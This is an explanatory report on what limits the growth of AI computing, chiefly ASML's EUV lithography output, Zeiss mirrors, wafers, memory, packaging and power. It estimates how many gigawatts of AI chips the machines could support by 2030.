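# Which inputs limit the growth of AI computing: lithography machines, cleanrooms, chips and power

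## What a gigawatt of AI computing needs, and how to measure the growth of an input

AI computing is the work that specialised chips do in datacentres to train AI models and run them for users. Most of the world's supply is only a few years old. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a common unit.

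More AI computing requires lithography machines, factory space, silicon, memory, packaging lines and electricity. These come from separate industries that expand at very different speeds. A shortage of one input leaves spare capacity in the others, so adding more of those yields no more computing. The scarcest input at a given time is called the binding constraint. How much AI computing the world has in 2030 therefore depends on which inputs become scarce and how quickly their suppliers can add more.

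### From lithography machine to datacentre

Manufacturers make many chips at once on a wafer, a thin silicon disc. The factory is called a fab, and its production tools stand in a cleanroom, a hall with almost no dust in the air. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the process in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026. A wafer passes through thousands of steps that deposit or remove material. Lithography instead sets the pattern that later steps follow. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto it from a mask, which works like a stencil.

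A wafer of the 3 nm node has about 70 of these patterned layers. (A node is a generation of manufacturing technology; 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm run from older to newer.) About 20 of the 70 layers are so fine that they need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light pattern the coarser layers. An EUV pass is one exposure of a whole wafer in an EUV machine.

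AI computing uses logic chips and DRAM chips. Logic chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, do the calculations. DRAM is ordinary working memory, which its makers stack into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI. HBM sits beside the logic chip and supplies it with data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two on one base. In CoWoS, the version sold by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the base includes a thin layer of silicon wiring with far denser connections than conventional packaging. Very few companies make these chips or package them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists TSMC for the logic wafers and the packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for HBM.

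Each finished logic wafer yields dozens of usable AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the packaged chip ships about ten weeks after the wafer leaves the fab, with packaging taking most of that time. Other firms then build the chips into servers, with networking and cooling, and install them in a datacentre. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months from delivery to paid use, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. The electricity comes from the public grid or from generators at the datacentre (on-site power).

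### Why the industry counts in gigawatts

Companies plan AI computing and sign contracts for it in gigawatts, because every chip draws power and datacentre builders have to arrange that power in advance. OpenAI, for example, reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Chip counts would be misleading, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones and each designer's chips differ.

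One gigawatt of AI capacity means enough AI servers to draw one billion watts when running. This figure, called critical IT power, excludes cooling and the losses in moving and converting electricity, for which Patel adds 20–30%. Generation needs a further margin, because a power plant delivers less on average than its nameplate capacity, which is the most it can produce. Patel gives the example of PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States, which plans for roughly 20% more capacity than it needs and assumes that its turbines run at 90% of nameplate capacity. With all these allowances, one gigawatt of servers needs roughly 1.6 to 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate generation. News reports often confuse the server power that AI companies cite with the nameplate capacity that turbine makers cite.

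Measuring AI computing in gigawatts understates its growth, because a gigawatt of new chips computes more than a gigawatt of old ones. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year in 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold a year.

### What one gigawatt takes

Patel's estimate is for Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips that was about to launch when he gave it. A gigawatt of Rubin takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Memory accounts for almost three-quarters of the wafers, although a DRAM wafer needs fewer EUV passes than a 3 nm one. Patel calculates that these wafers require about three and a half EUV machines.

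Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs produced about 445,000 wafers at 3 nm in the last quarter of 2025. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would have been enough for about eight gigawatts of Rubin if none had been used for phones, computers or anything else.

Patel estimates that the whole gigawatt costs about $50 billion, including the datacentre. Other estimates are lower. S&P Global (2026) gives $25–30 billion in capital costs, using an estimate from September 2025. Epoch AI puts the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. The chips probably account for much of the gap, since Rubin is newer and more expensive and the Indiana campus uses chips that Amazon designed. A reasonable estimate is $50 billion for a gigawatt of the latest Nvidia hardware and about $30 billion for a gigawatt of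 older or cheaper hardware.

### The scarcest input sets the output

The simplest model of all this treats AI capacity as a recipe with fixed proportions. Take the amount of each input available in a year and divide it by the amount that one gigawatt requires. The answer is the number of gigawatts that input allows, and the smallest of these answers is the output:

output = min(a₁/r₁, a₂/r₂, a₃/r₃, …)

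Here a is the amount available and r is the amount needed per gigawatt. For example, with 550,000 wafers at 3 nm, the first term would be 550,000 / 55,000, or 10 gigawatts. The numbers in the table below are all invented.

| Gigawatts a year that each input allows | At the start | After doubling power | After adding memory instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DRAM wafers | 8 | 8 | 11 |
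| Advanced packaging | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Power | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| **Output** | **8** | **8** | **10** |

Doubling the power supply adds no computing capacity, because there is still only enough memory for 8 gigawatts. Adding enough memory for 3 more gigawatts raises the total by only 2, because the logic wafers run out at 10. When one shortage is relieved, another input becomes the limit, which is why the binding constraint on AI computing has moved from one industry to another.

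In practice, the proportions are less rigid than this. A designer can put less memory on each chip, and a datacentre owner who cannot get a grid connection can buy generators. AI companies can also outbid other buyers for some inputs. Epoch AI says AI chip designers could outbid phone and computer makers for logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely into AI chips, so the designers had hardly anyone to outbid and had to wait for new capacity. The model therefore works best for inputs with no substitute and no other large buyer.

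### Four meanings of "slow"

People in the industry often call an input "slow" to expand, and they can mean four separate things by it.

One is a long lead time, meaning a long wait between ordering an input and being able to use it. Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build and a datacentre less than one; Amazon has built datacentres in as little as eight months. A long lead time limits growth most when demand rises unexpectedly. If fab owners had foreseen the demand three years earlier and built for it, the same lead time would not delay anyone.

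A low yearly growth rate is a different problem from a long delivery time. Suppose a part arrives six months after it is ordered, but its makers increase output by only 5% a year. Total supply then takes about 14 years to double, even though no buyer waits long. Forecasting solves this only if the makers respond by expanding faster.

An input can also have a low ceiling, meaning that output cannot pass a certain level within the period in question, whatever buyers pay. Patel argues that EUV machines have such a ceiling. Even with a very aggressive expansion, he says, ASML would make only a little over 100 a year by 2030, because the machines depend on a long chain of specialised suppliers and on workers who take years to train.

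Finally, a supplier may be able to expand and choose not to. Chip companies remember earlier booms that ended with idle factories, and Patel thinks most of them do not believe the AI companies' forecasts of demand. He makes the same complaint about ASML, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a supplier is unable to expand or unwilling. Money can persuade an unwilling supplier. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines to go in them, which would take the risk of a bust off the supplier. If the supply of machines could not grow, the same offer would only change who gets them.

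### Machines delivered and machines in use

Growth rates can be hard to compare because some describe annual shipments (the machines delivered in one year) and others describe the installed base (all the machines in use, including those from earlier years). The two seldom grow at the same rate. Suppose an industry has 100 machines in use and never retires any. It receives 20 more in the first year, and annual shipments grow 30% each year after that.

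| Year | Shipments | Installed base at year's end | Growth of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 120 | 20% |
| 2 | 26 | 146 | 22% |
| 3 | 34 | 180 | 23% |
| 4 | 44 | 224 | 24% |
| 5 | 57 | 281 | 26% |

The base's annual growth rate is the year's shipments divided by the base at the start of the year. Adding 20 machines to a base of 100 is 20% growth, however fast shipments are growing. If shipments kept rising by 30% a year for many years, the base's growth rate would gradually approach 30%. If shipments stayed flat after year 5, the base would still gain 57 machines in year 6, or 20%.

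In a young industry, by contrast, the installed base grows faster than shipments. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. For the stock to triple, the year's additions had to be twice as large as everything that existed before.

Fabs use all their working lithography machines to make each year's chips, so annual shipments of AI chips depend on the installed base of these machines. If the base grows by 25%, AI chip output also grows by about 25%, unless the machines get faster, fabs shift capacity from other products to AI chips, or designers get more computing out of each wafer. Turbine shipments, by contrast, can be compared directly with the AI capacity that builders add in the same year, because datacentres keep their generators for years and each year's new datacentres need new ones.

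### How fast AI computing and spending are growing

In the newest figures, from October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when buyers rushed for the H100 after ChatGPT's release, it grew roughly sixfold. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin in the quarter that ended in July.

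The useful work this computing does can grow at a different rate from its raw capacity. The capacity to run AI agents, for example, also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Li's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that raw computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year and agent capacity 4.6×.

Spending has grown more slowly than computing, since each dollar buys more computing every year. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that capital spending by Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70% a year, reaching nearly $500 billion in 2025. Growth shows no sign of slowing in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion in the third quarter for the same companies excluding Oracle, 84% more than a year earlier. The four plan to spend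 $720–740 billion over the full year and expect to spend more in 2027; Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely.

These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the spending comes before the computing it pays for. According to Patel, part of Google's 2026 budget goes to deposits on turbines that will arrive in 2028 and 2029. Late deliveries can also delay spending. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Money may also become scarce. The free cash flow of Fitzgerald's four companies, which is the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year.

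An input can grow by less than 2.5 times a year and still keep pace, because newer chips get more computing out of each watt and each wafer. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that shipments of Google's TPU chips through its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. For power, OpenAI's figures give a rough conversion, since its computing grew fourfold while its gigawatts tripled, a gain of about a third per watt each year. If the whole industry gains at that rate, sustaining the current growth of 2.5 times a year in new computing would take about 1.9 times as many new gigawatts each year, starting from the 20 or so that Patel expected builders to add in the United States in 2026.

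## EUV lithography machines: how many ASML can build

ASML expects to ship about 65 EUV machines in 2026. Chipmakers need them for the finest layers of both logic chips and DRAM, and ASML is the only supplier. Forecasts of ASML's output rose sharply during the year. In March, Patel expected a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, and by July ASML (2026) was investigating capacity for about 110 in 2028. A physical limit does not change that much in four months, so the apparent limit on output came partly from caution about demand and partly from the difficulty of building the machines.

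### How an EUV machine works

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The best DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and EUV machines use 13.5. Nearly every material absorbs EUV light, including glass and air, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses as it does in a DUV machine. Patel describes four main parts of an EUV machine: a light source, a set of mirrors, a stage that carries the mask and a stage that carries the wafer.

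The light source makes EUV light by releasing tiny droplets of tin and hitting each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape. The third is much stronger and excites the tin until it gives off EUV light, which a collector gathers and directs towards the mirrors. Every pulse has to hit its droplet exactly. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns, builds the sources and depends on a complex supply chain of its own. It has to raise output while the design is changing to increase the source's power from 500 watts to 1,000.

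The mirrors come from Zeiss, a German optics company. Each has many extremely thin layers and a curve that focuses the light as a lens would. A flaw in a layer or a slight error in the curve spoils the image. Patel thinks a machine has about 18 mirrors, so 65 machines a year would need about 1,200 and 110 would need about 2,000. These quantities are too small for mass production, and Patel describes the work as close to a craft. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it, all so specialised that the company cannot quickly train more.

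The two stages move the mask and the wafer in opposite directions while the light scans across them. Each exposure covers 26 by 33 millimetres. The stages then shift to the next area and repeat, dozens of times per wafer, accelerating at about nine times the force of gravity. Each new pattern must line up with the layers beneath it to within about three nanometres, an accuracy engineers call overlay. The errors of the separate parts add up, so most parts must move with an accuracy of less than one nanometre. The mask stage comes from Connecticut and the wafer stage from Europe.

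ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands and tests it. Workers then take it apart, fly it to the customer on many planes, rebuild it in the fab and test it again. The whole process takes many months, according to Patel. Higher output therefore requires more installation teams at customers' fabs as well as more capacity in the Netherlands.

ASML relies on more than ten thousand companies, counting its suppliers' own suppliers. A machine that sells for $300–400 million cannot leave the factory with a part missing, so the slowest supplier limits how fast ASML can build machines.

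### Why ASML missed its 2022 target

In 2022, ASML told investors that it wanted the capacity to build 90 EUV machines and 600 DUV machines a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*. ASML's annual results show that it sold 31 EUV machines in 2020, 42 in 2021, 40 in 2022, 53 in 2023, 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Sales in 2025 were just over half the planned EUV capacity. Actual capacity also fell short, since ASML puts its EUV capacity for 2026 at only about 65.

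Weak demand explains most of the gap. SemiAnalysis doubted from the start that ASML could ship so many machines or that customers would want them. In late 2022 it saw fabs running further and further below capacity and expected the shortage of lithography machines to end in 2023. ASML believed the shortage was so severe that a downturn would hardly affect it.

Orders in 2024 supported the doubts. ASML (2024) reported €1.4 billion of new EUV orders for the third quarter of 2024. Even at $150 million each, the price of the earliest EUV machines, that would have bought only about ten. To sell 90 machines a year, ASML would need 22 or 23 orders a quarter. Orders vary a lot between quarters, but EUV sales also fell over the full year. AI chips were already scarce, but mainly because packaging and HBM were in short supply, which is probably why the scarcity had not yet brought ASML many orders.

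Customers did not order 90 machines for 2025, so it is unknown whether ASML could have built that many. Zeiss's mirrors might have run short. Zeiss began to expand its Oberkochen site in May 2022 and moved into a new office building there only in July 2026, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026).

### How the forecasts changed during 2026

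In October 2025, ASML (2025) reported that quarterly EUV orders had recovered to €3.6 billion, but it told investors only that 2026 sales would not fall below those of 2025. A year later, it expected 2026 sales of €44–45 billion, more than a third higher than in 2025.

In March 2026, Patel forecast that ASML's production would rise from about 70 machines a year to 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030, or roughly 10% a year. In July, ASML itself planned to grow much faster. It put its 2026 capacity at around 65 machines, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028.

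| EUV machines a year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March 2026 | 70 | 80 | no figure | a little over 100 |
| ASML, July 2026 | 65 | 85 | 110 (under investigation) | no figure |

ASML's numbers cover only standard EUV machines, known as low-NA. The company also expected 2026 sales of four or five High-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer patterns.

On this plan, ASML would pass Patel's figure for 2030 two years early and its own 2022 target three years late, both in 2028. The figure of 110 was not yet a firm commitment. On the July earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), finance chief Roger Dassen said that ASML did not have orders for 110 machines but was preparing for them because customers were signalling very strong demand. For 2027, orders already covered almost all the planned output.

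By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was saying that even with these increases, planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). In July he had told analysts that ASML had the capacity to meet demand. The company was now looking for ways to raise its 2028 capacity by more than the 30% already announced, and some customers had asked about placing orders for 2029 and 2030. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes Fouquet as saying "We have to do more," but he gave no new number of machines. ASML plans to update its longer-term outlook at an investor day on June 10, 2027.

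### Where the extra machines come from

In July, Fouquet told an analyst that ASML could achieve both 30% increases without a new cleanroom, by making better use of the ones it already had.

ASML assembles and tests its machines in enclosed bays that it calls cabins. Dassen explained that ASML was finding other space for the prototypes and research machines that occupied some cabins, so that every cabin could serve production, and was also shortening the time each machine spends in a cabin. The gains from the two measures multiply. To use invented numbers, if clearing out the research machines gives production 10% more cabins and each machine then takes 15% less time, output rises by a factor of 1.10 / 0.85, or about 29%, without any new building.

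Suppliers were doing the same. Dassen said that they and ASML had already invested heavily in the items with the longest lead times, and now had to get as much as possible out of that investment. He did not say when they had invested, but it may have been to meet the 2022 target, since Zeiss began its expansion that year. If so, ASML is now using some of the capacity built for that target, which it missed.

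Another analyst asked how soon a decision to expand would increase shipments. Dassen gave no fixed lead time. He said ASML raises its production rate a little every quarter, which adds up to 30% a year.

### DUV machines

The most advanced DUV machines are immersion machines, which print through a thin film of water. ASML has capacity for about 130 of these in 2026, roughly as many as it shipped in 2025. As with EUV, it plans to increase capacity in 2027 and possibly again in 2028. Each increase would be 30%, bringing capacity to about 170 and then 220 immersion machines. The warning in October about unmet demand covered more than EUV machines.

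ASML also missed its 2022 target of 600 DUV machines of all types. In the first three quarters of 2026, it sold 266 new lithography machines, including EUV machines. Sales rose each quarter, so ASML may sell about 400 over the full year.

A low forecast led to a shortage of immersion machines in 2026. Dassen said in the July call that ASML had decided in 2025 to have Zeiss prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers turned out to want. Zeiss's output therefore limited shipments in the first half of 2026, and ASML had to make up the shortfall in the second half.

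### How much of the limit was caution

Caution also explains much of why EUV forecasts are low. Once customers asked for more machines, ASML found that it could make almost 70% more within two years, without new halls or inventions. Dassen described the 85 machines planned for 2027 as a balance between what customers wanted and what ASML was asking of its suppliers. He said ASML would see whether it could make more if customers wanted them.

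Patel sees the same habit all along the supply chain. The AI companies know how much computing they need, Nvidia plans for a little less, and the firms further down cut the figure again, some of them by half. If each of four companies in a row builds for 90% of what its customer asks, the last one builds for only 66% of the original demand. ASML comes after the AI company, the chip designer and the chipmaker, and Zeiss comes after ASML.

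ASML has reasons to be careful about expanding. Patel estimates that the EUV machines for a gigawatt of Rubin chips cost about $1.2 billion, out of a total of some $50 billion. If the boom ended, ASML and its suppliers would have idle factories and surplus specialists after earning only a small share of the money. They are now better protected. Fouquet told analysts that chipmakers were signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which gave the chipmakers the confidence to add a lot of capacity. Dassen said chipmakers were also sharing forecasts with ASML that reached several years ahead.

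In October, ASML admitted that its supply for 2027 would fall short, but it was seeking extra capacity only for 2028 and later. It announced no additional machines for 2027, even though it had willing customers and more than a year until the end of that year. About 85 machines therefore looks close to the physical limit for 2027, although faster models and upgrades to older machines will also increase the number of wafers fabs can expose. The figure for 2028 is less certain.

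Zeiss is the most likely obstacle to much higher output. ASML stated in its 2025 annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits its output of lithography machines (reported in James 2026, *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*). Diverting capacity from High-NA machines would not help, because Zeiss makes their mirrors with completely different equipment.

Zeiss is more confident. Frank Rohmund, who runs its semiconductor division, said it could meet the high demand, according to Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026). The Oberkochen expansion will add about 25,000 square metres for production and related work, and Zeiss is also counting on a new factory. But Rohmund said this in August, two months before ASML concluded that its own plans were too small.

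### When the new campus can help

ASML's existing cleanrooms will fill up at some point. The company has not said whether it could build more machines in them than the roughly 110 a year it was considering in July. On September 8, 2026, it began building a second large campus in Eindhoven, a few kilometres from its main site. The campus could eventually have space for up to 20,000 workers, compared with the more than 44,500 people ASML now employs worldwide (Hsiao, 2026, *ASML chooses Netherlands for major expansion after warning it could build abroad*).

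The campus will come too late for the increases planned so far. Dassen said it would contribute "beyond 2028". *ASML starts building new manufacturing campus to meet growing demand* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that ASML expects to complete the first phase in 2029, with room for at least 3,000 employees. The schedule seems to have slipped during the year. *ASML's BIC expansion gets the final green light* (Roos, 2026) reports that in March ASML still hoped to have the first 5,000 people there by early 2028.

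The first phase of the campus will include new cleanroom space, but most of its staff will move from other ASML sites, so it will relieve a shortage of space more than a shortage of specialists. ASML could also use the space those teams leave for more assembly. The campus will probably add little to chip production before 2030, because a machine finished there in late 2029 will still need months of shipping, rebuilding and testing before it exposes any wafers for sale.

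If the existing halls and Zeiss's mirrors hold ASML's output at about 110 machines a year from 2028 until the campus is running, ASML may build only slightly more than that in 2030. If it could keep increasing output by 30% a year, it would build about 145 machines in 2029 and 185 in 2030. The lower end of this range is more likely, because a new building takes ASML about three years and has taken Zeiss about four, and neither company can quickly train people to work in it. Even the lower end is above Patel's March forecast.

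## How many gigawatts of chips the EUV machines allow by 2030

In March 2026, Patel estimated that by 2030 the world's EUV machines could make enough chips for 200 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year. He put the current pace at 20 to 30 gigawatts. The 200 is a ceiling because it assumes that every EUV machine is used only for AI chips and their memory. Some of its inputs are also rough. The two most uncertain are the machines' speed and AI's share of their time, and each could change the estimate by a factor of two or more.

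### Patel's calculation

A gigawatt of Rubin chips requires 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. Each wafer needs about 20 EUV passes, for 1.1 million passes in all. The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt per year = 2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4

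Patel rounds this to three and a half machines per gigawatt, so each machine allows almost 0.3 gigawatts of new chips each year it runs.

Patel starts from the 250 to 300 EUV machines that chipmakers had in early 2026. This fits ASML's annual results, which add up to 258 machines sold from 2020 to 2025, not counting those sold earlier. Adding his forecast of shipments gives about 700 machines by the end of 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of yearly output, that is enough for 200 gigawatts of chips a year.

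AI companies' ambitions exceed that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much, and Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029. These total about 256 gigawatts a year.

### The same calculation with ASML's newer plan

Under its July 2026 plan, ASML would ship more machines than Patel expected. The table shows the results if shipments stay at 110 a year after 2028 and if they keep growing by 30% a year.

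| Shipments | Machines at the end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year with all of them running | Gigawatts of chips made during 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March 2026 | 700 | 200 | 175 |
| ASML's plan, flat after 2028 | 730–780 | 210–225 | 180–195 |
| ASML's plan, 30% growth continuing | 840–890 | 240–255 | 190–205 |

The last column is lower because machines that arrive late in a year add little to that year's output. Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* gives four to six months for installation and testing at the customer's fab. If this takes five months, a machine that ships at the start of July 2030 runs for only one month of that year, and one that ships in August doesn't start running until 2031. If ASML ships 110 machines evenly over 2030, they produce as much that year as 19 machines running all year.

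If production of EUV machines kept growing after 2028, chipmakers would have about 110 more machines by the end of 2030, but chip output that year would rise by only about 10 gigawatts. Most of the benefit would come in 2031 and later. Some of the chips made in 2030 would also not reach datacentres until 2031, because packaging takes weeks. The effects of ASML's larger plan and the delay in installing machines roughly cancel out, so 200 gigawatts is still a reasonable rough estimate of the ceiling in 2030.

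### How fast the machines run

ASML's machines are rated for much more than 75 wafers an hour. Live in the Future gives 160 for the NXE:3600D, an older model, and 230 for the newer NXE:3800E. It assumes the world's machines average 200 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year, or 1.4 million passes per machine. Making a gigawatt of chips a year would then take only 1.4 machines, and 700 machines could make 490 gigawatts of chips a year.

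The rated speed depends on the dose, which is the amount of light energy that reaches each square centimetre of the wafer. The rating of 230 wafers an hour assumes a dose of 30 millijoules. Fabs often use a larger dose, which takes longer, because too little light causes random defects in the finest patterns. But dose alone is unlikely to explain Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour. That is about a third of the rated speed, and a fab would need a dose of more than 90 millijoules to slow a machine that much. Older machines, test wafers and waiting for other tools probably account for some of the gap, and Patel may also have chosen a cautious number.

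An average of 200 passes an hour looks too high, though. At that rate, the 280 machines Live in the Future counts would make 392 million passes a year. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 the world was making about 1.8 million wafers a year at 3 nm, which need 36 million passes. Other nodes and DRAM would have to use more than 90% of the capacity. If they used much less, chipmakers would have spare capacity and would be unlikely to order every machine ASML can build.

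Enverus, an energy research company, estimates that AI accounted for 20–25% of EUV passes in 2025, which also supports Patel's figure of three and a half machines per gigawatt. At that rate, the 20 to 30 gigawatts of 2026 would occupy 70 to 105 machines, or roughly a quarter to a third of those running. At 1.4 machines per gigawatt, they would occupy only about 10–15%, which would mean that AI's share had fallen during a boom. This is weak evidence, because Enverus may have assumed a similar machine speed to Patel's. The real average is probably closer to 75 wafers an hour than to 200. At 120 wafers an hour, for example, the ceiling would be 320 gigawatts.

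The oldest machines affect the ceiling less. Patel assumes that all of them stay in use until 2030, although he says the first ones were much slower than today's. If chipmakers retired all 31 machines that ASML sold in 2020, the ceiling would fall by less than 10 gigawatts.

### How many passes each wafer needs

Patel does not say how many EUV passes a DRAM wafer takes, but his total implies roughly five. Live in the Future gives 10 to 14 EUV layers for a 5 nm wafer from TSMC, so the 6,000 wafers at 5 nm need about 70,000 passes. Subtracting these and the passes for the 3 nm wafers from Patel's total leaves about 830,000 for the 170,000 DRAM wafers.

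The number of EUV passes per DRAM wafer differs between generations of DRAM and is rising. According to StatementDog, ASML told analysts in July that 1b and 1c, the two generations whose production is growing fastest, use more EUV layers than earlier ones. Each extra pass per DRAM wafer adds 170,000 passes to the total needed for a gigawatt of chips. With three passes per wafer instead of five, the ceiling would be about 240 gigawatts, and with eight it would be about 160.

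Logic wafers also need more EUV passes with each node. The number of layers rose from 10 to 14 at 5 nm to about 15 at Samsung's 4 nm node and 20 or more at 3 nm. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute* forecasts that TSMC's next two nodes will need still more. If logic wafers in 2030 take 25 passes instead of 20, the ceiling falls to about 175 gigawatts.

A change in chip design could offset this. Rubin chips draw about 18 kilowatts per 3 nm wafer used to make them. If chips in 2030 draw 25% more power per wafer, each gigawatt will need 20% fewer logic wafers.

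### AI's share of the passes

Phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need chips that only EUV machines can make economically. Enverus expects AI's share of EUV passes to reach about 30% by 2030, which would reduce the 200 gigawatts to 60. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints* suggests a range of 60 to 150 gigawatts. It cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI takes 60% of 3 nm wafers in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. AI's share of all EUV passes is lower, because the machines also make chips on other nodes and memory for other products.

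Enverus forecasts AI chip production of 25 gigawatts in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. That already looks out of date, because the industry is adding about that much now. If AI does take 86% of 3 nm wafers in 2027, a share of half to two-thirds of all passes by 2030 is more plausible than 30%.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 machines |
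|---|---|---|
| None (Patel's figures) | 3.5 | 200 |
| 120 wafers an hour | 2.2 | 320 |
| 200 wafers an hour, 7,000 hours a year | 1.4 | 490 |
| 3 EUV passes per DRAM wafer | 2.9 | 240 |
| 8 EUV passes per DRAM wafer | 4.4 | 160 |
| 25 EUV passes per 3 nm or newer wafer | 4.0 | 175 |
| AI gets two-thirds of all passes | 3.5 | 133 |
| AI gets 30% of all passes | 3.5 | 60 |

The errors can cancel out. If machines run 50% faster than Patel assumes but AI gets only two-thirds of the passes, the estimate is still 200 gigawatts.

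### Faster machines and upgrades

Patel left out future gains in machine speed to keep his calculation simple, but ASML is already delivering some. According to StatementDog, Dassen told analysts in July that ASML plans to ship 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026, and that these will add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines. The average machine shipped in 2027 will therefore have about 12% more capacity, mainly because ASML is selling the last of its slower 3600D machines in 2026.

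Chipmakers can also speed up the machines they own. Live in the Future estimates that a 3600D becomes 30–40% faster with the light source and wafer stages of the newer model. Upgrading half of the world's machines this way would raise the ceiling by 15–20%. The upgrades also need no new imaging mirrors from Zeiss, which are the main obstacle to building new machines.

Chipmakers are buying many upgrades. ASML's sales of service and upgrades grew from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure was higher than ASML had forecast, and Evertiq attributes the difference to demand for upgrades that make machines faster.

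A stronger light source will bring a larger gain. KitGuru's *ASML machines could yield 50% more chips by 2030* reports that ASML has raised the source's power from 600 watts to 1,000, which should increase a machine's speed from 220 wafers an hour to about 330 by the end of the decade. Speed rises less than power because a machine also spends time moving and swapping wafers. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints* reports that ASML can offer the new source as an upgrade for existing machines. If all of them had it, the ceiling would rise from 200 to 300 gigawatts. But the source will arrive around 2030, so few machines will have it in time to affect that year's chips.

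A rough central estimate for 2030 is 115 to 155 gigawatts of AI chips. It starts from 190 gigawatts, the middle of the range for output during the year on ASML's plan. It assumes that machines run 40% faster than Patel assumed, partly because his figure was low and partly because of upgrades. It also assumes that logic wafers need 25 passes and that AI gets between half and two-thirds of the total.

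That would be about five times the current pace, but too little to sustain today's growth. If builders add 20 gigawatts in 2026 and 1.9 times as many each year after that, they will want about 140 in 2029 and 260 in 2030. EUV machines would start to limit AI computing around 2029. Patel expects this in 2028 or 2029.

### High-NA machines

Some patterns are too fine for a standard EUV machine to print in one exposure, so the fab prints the layer in two or three. High-NA machines can print such a layer in one exposure because they gather light over a wider angle. Their numerical aperture (NA), a measure of that angle, is 0.55 instead of 0.33. Intel found that High-NA could replace three exposures with one, according to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*.

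The first High-NA model processes 110 wafers an hour and its successor, the EXE:5200B, processes 175, according to Wccftech. A standard machine that runs at 220 wafers an hour finishes only 73 an hour on a layer that needs three exposures, so one EXE:5200B finishes as many wafers as 2.4 standard machines on that layer. The EXE:5200B is slower than the standard machine on layers that need only one standard exposure. It also prints half the area per exposure, which is awkward for the biggest AI chips because they fill the whole area of a standard exposure.

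ASML announced in July that Intel was the first to use High-NA for a logic chip in high-volume production (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). The chip is a PC processor, and Intel uses High-NA for only some of its layers. Intel can print those layers on either High-NA or standard EUV machines and gets as many working chips with either, so its High-NA machines add to the output of its standard ones.

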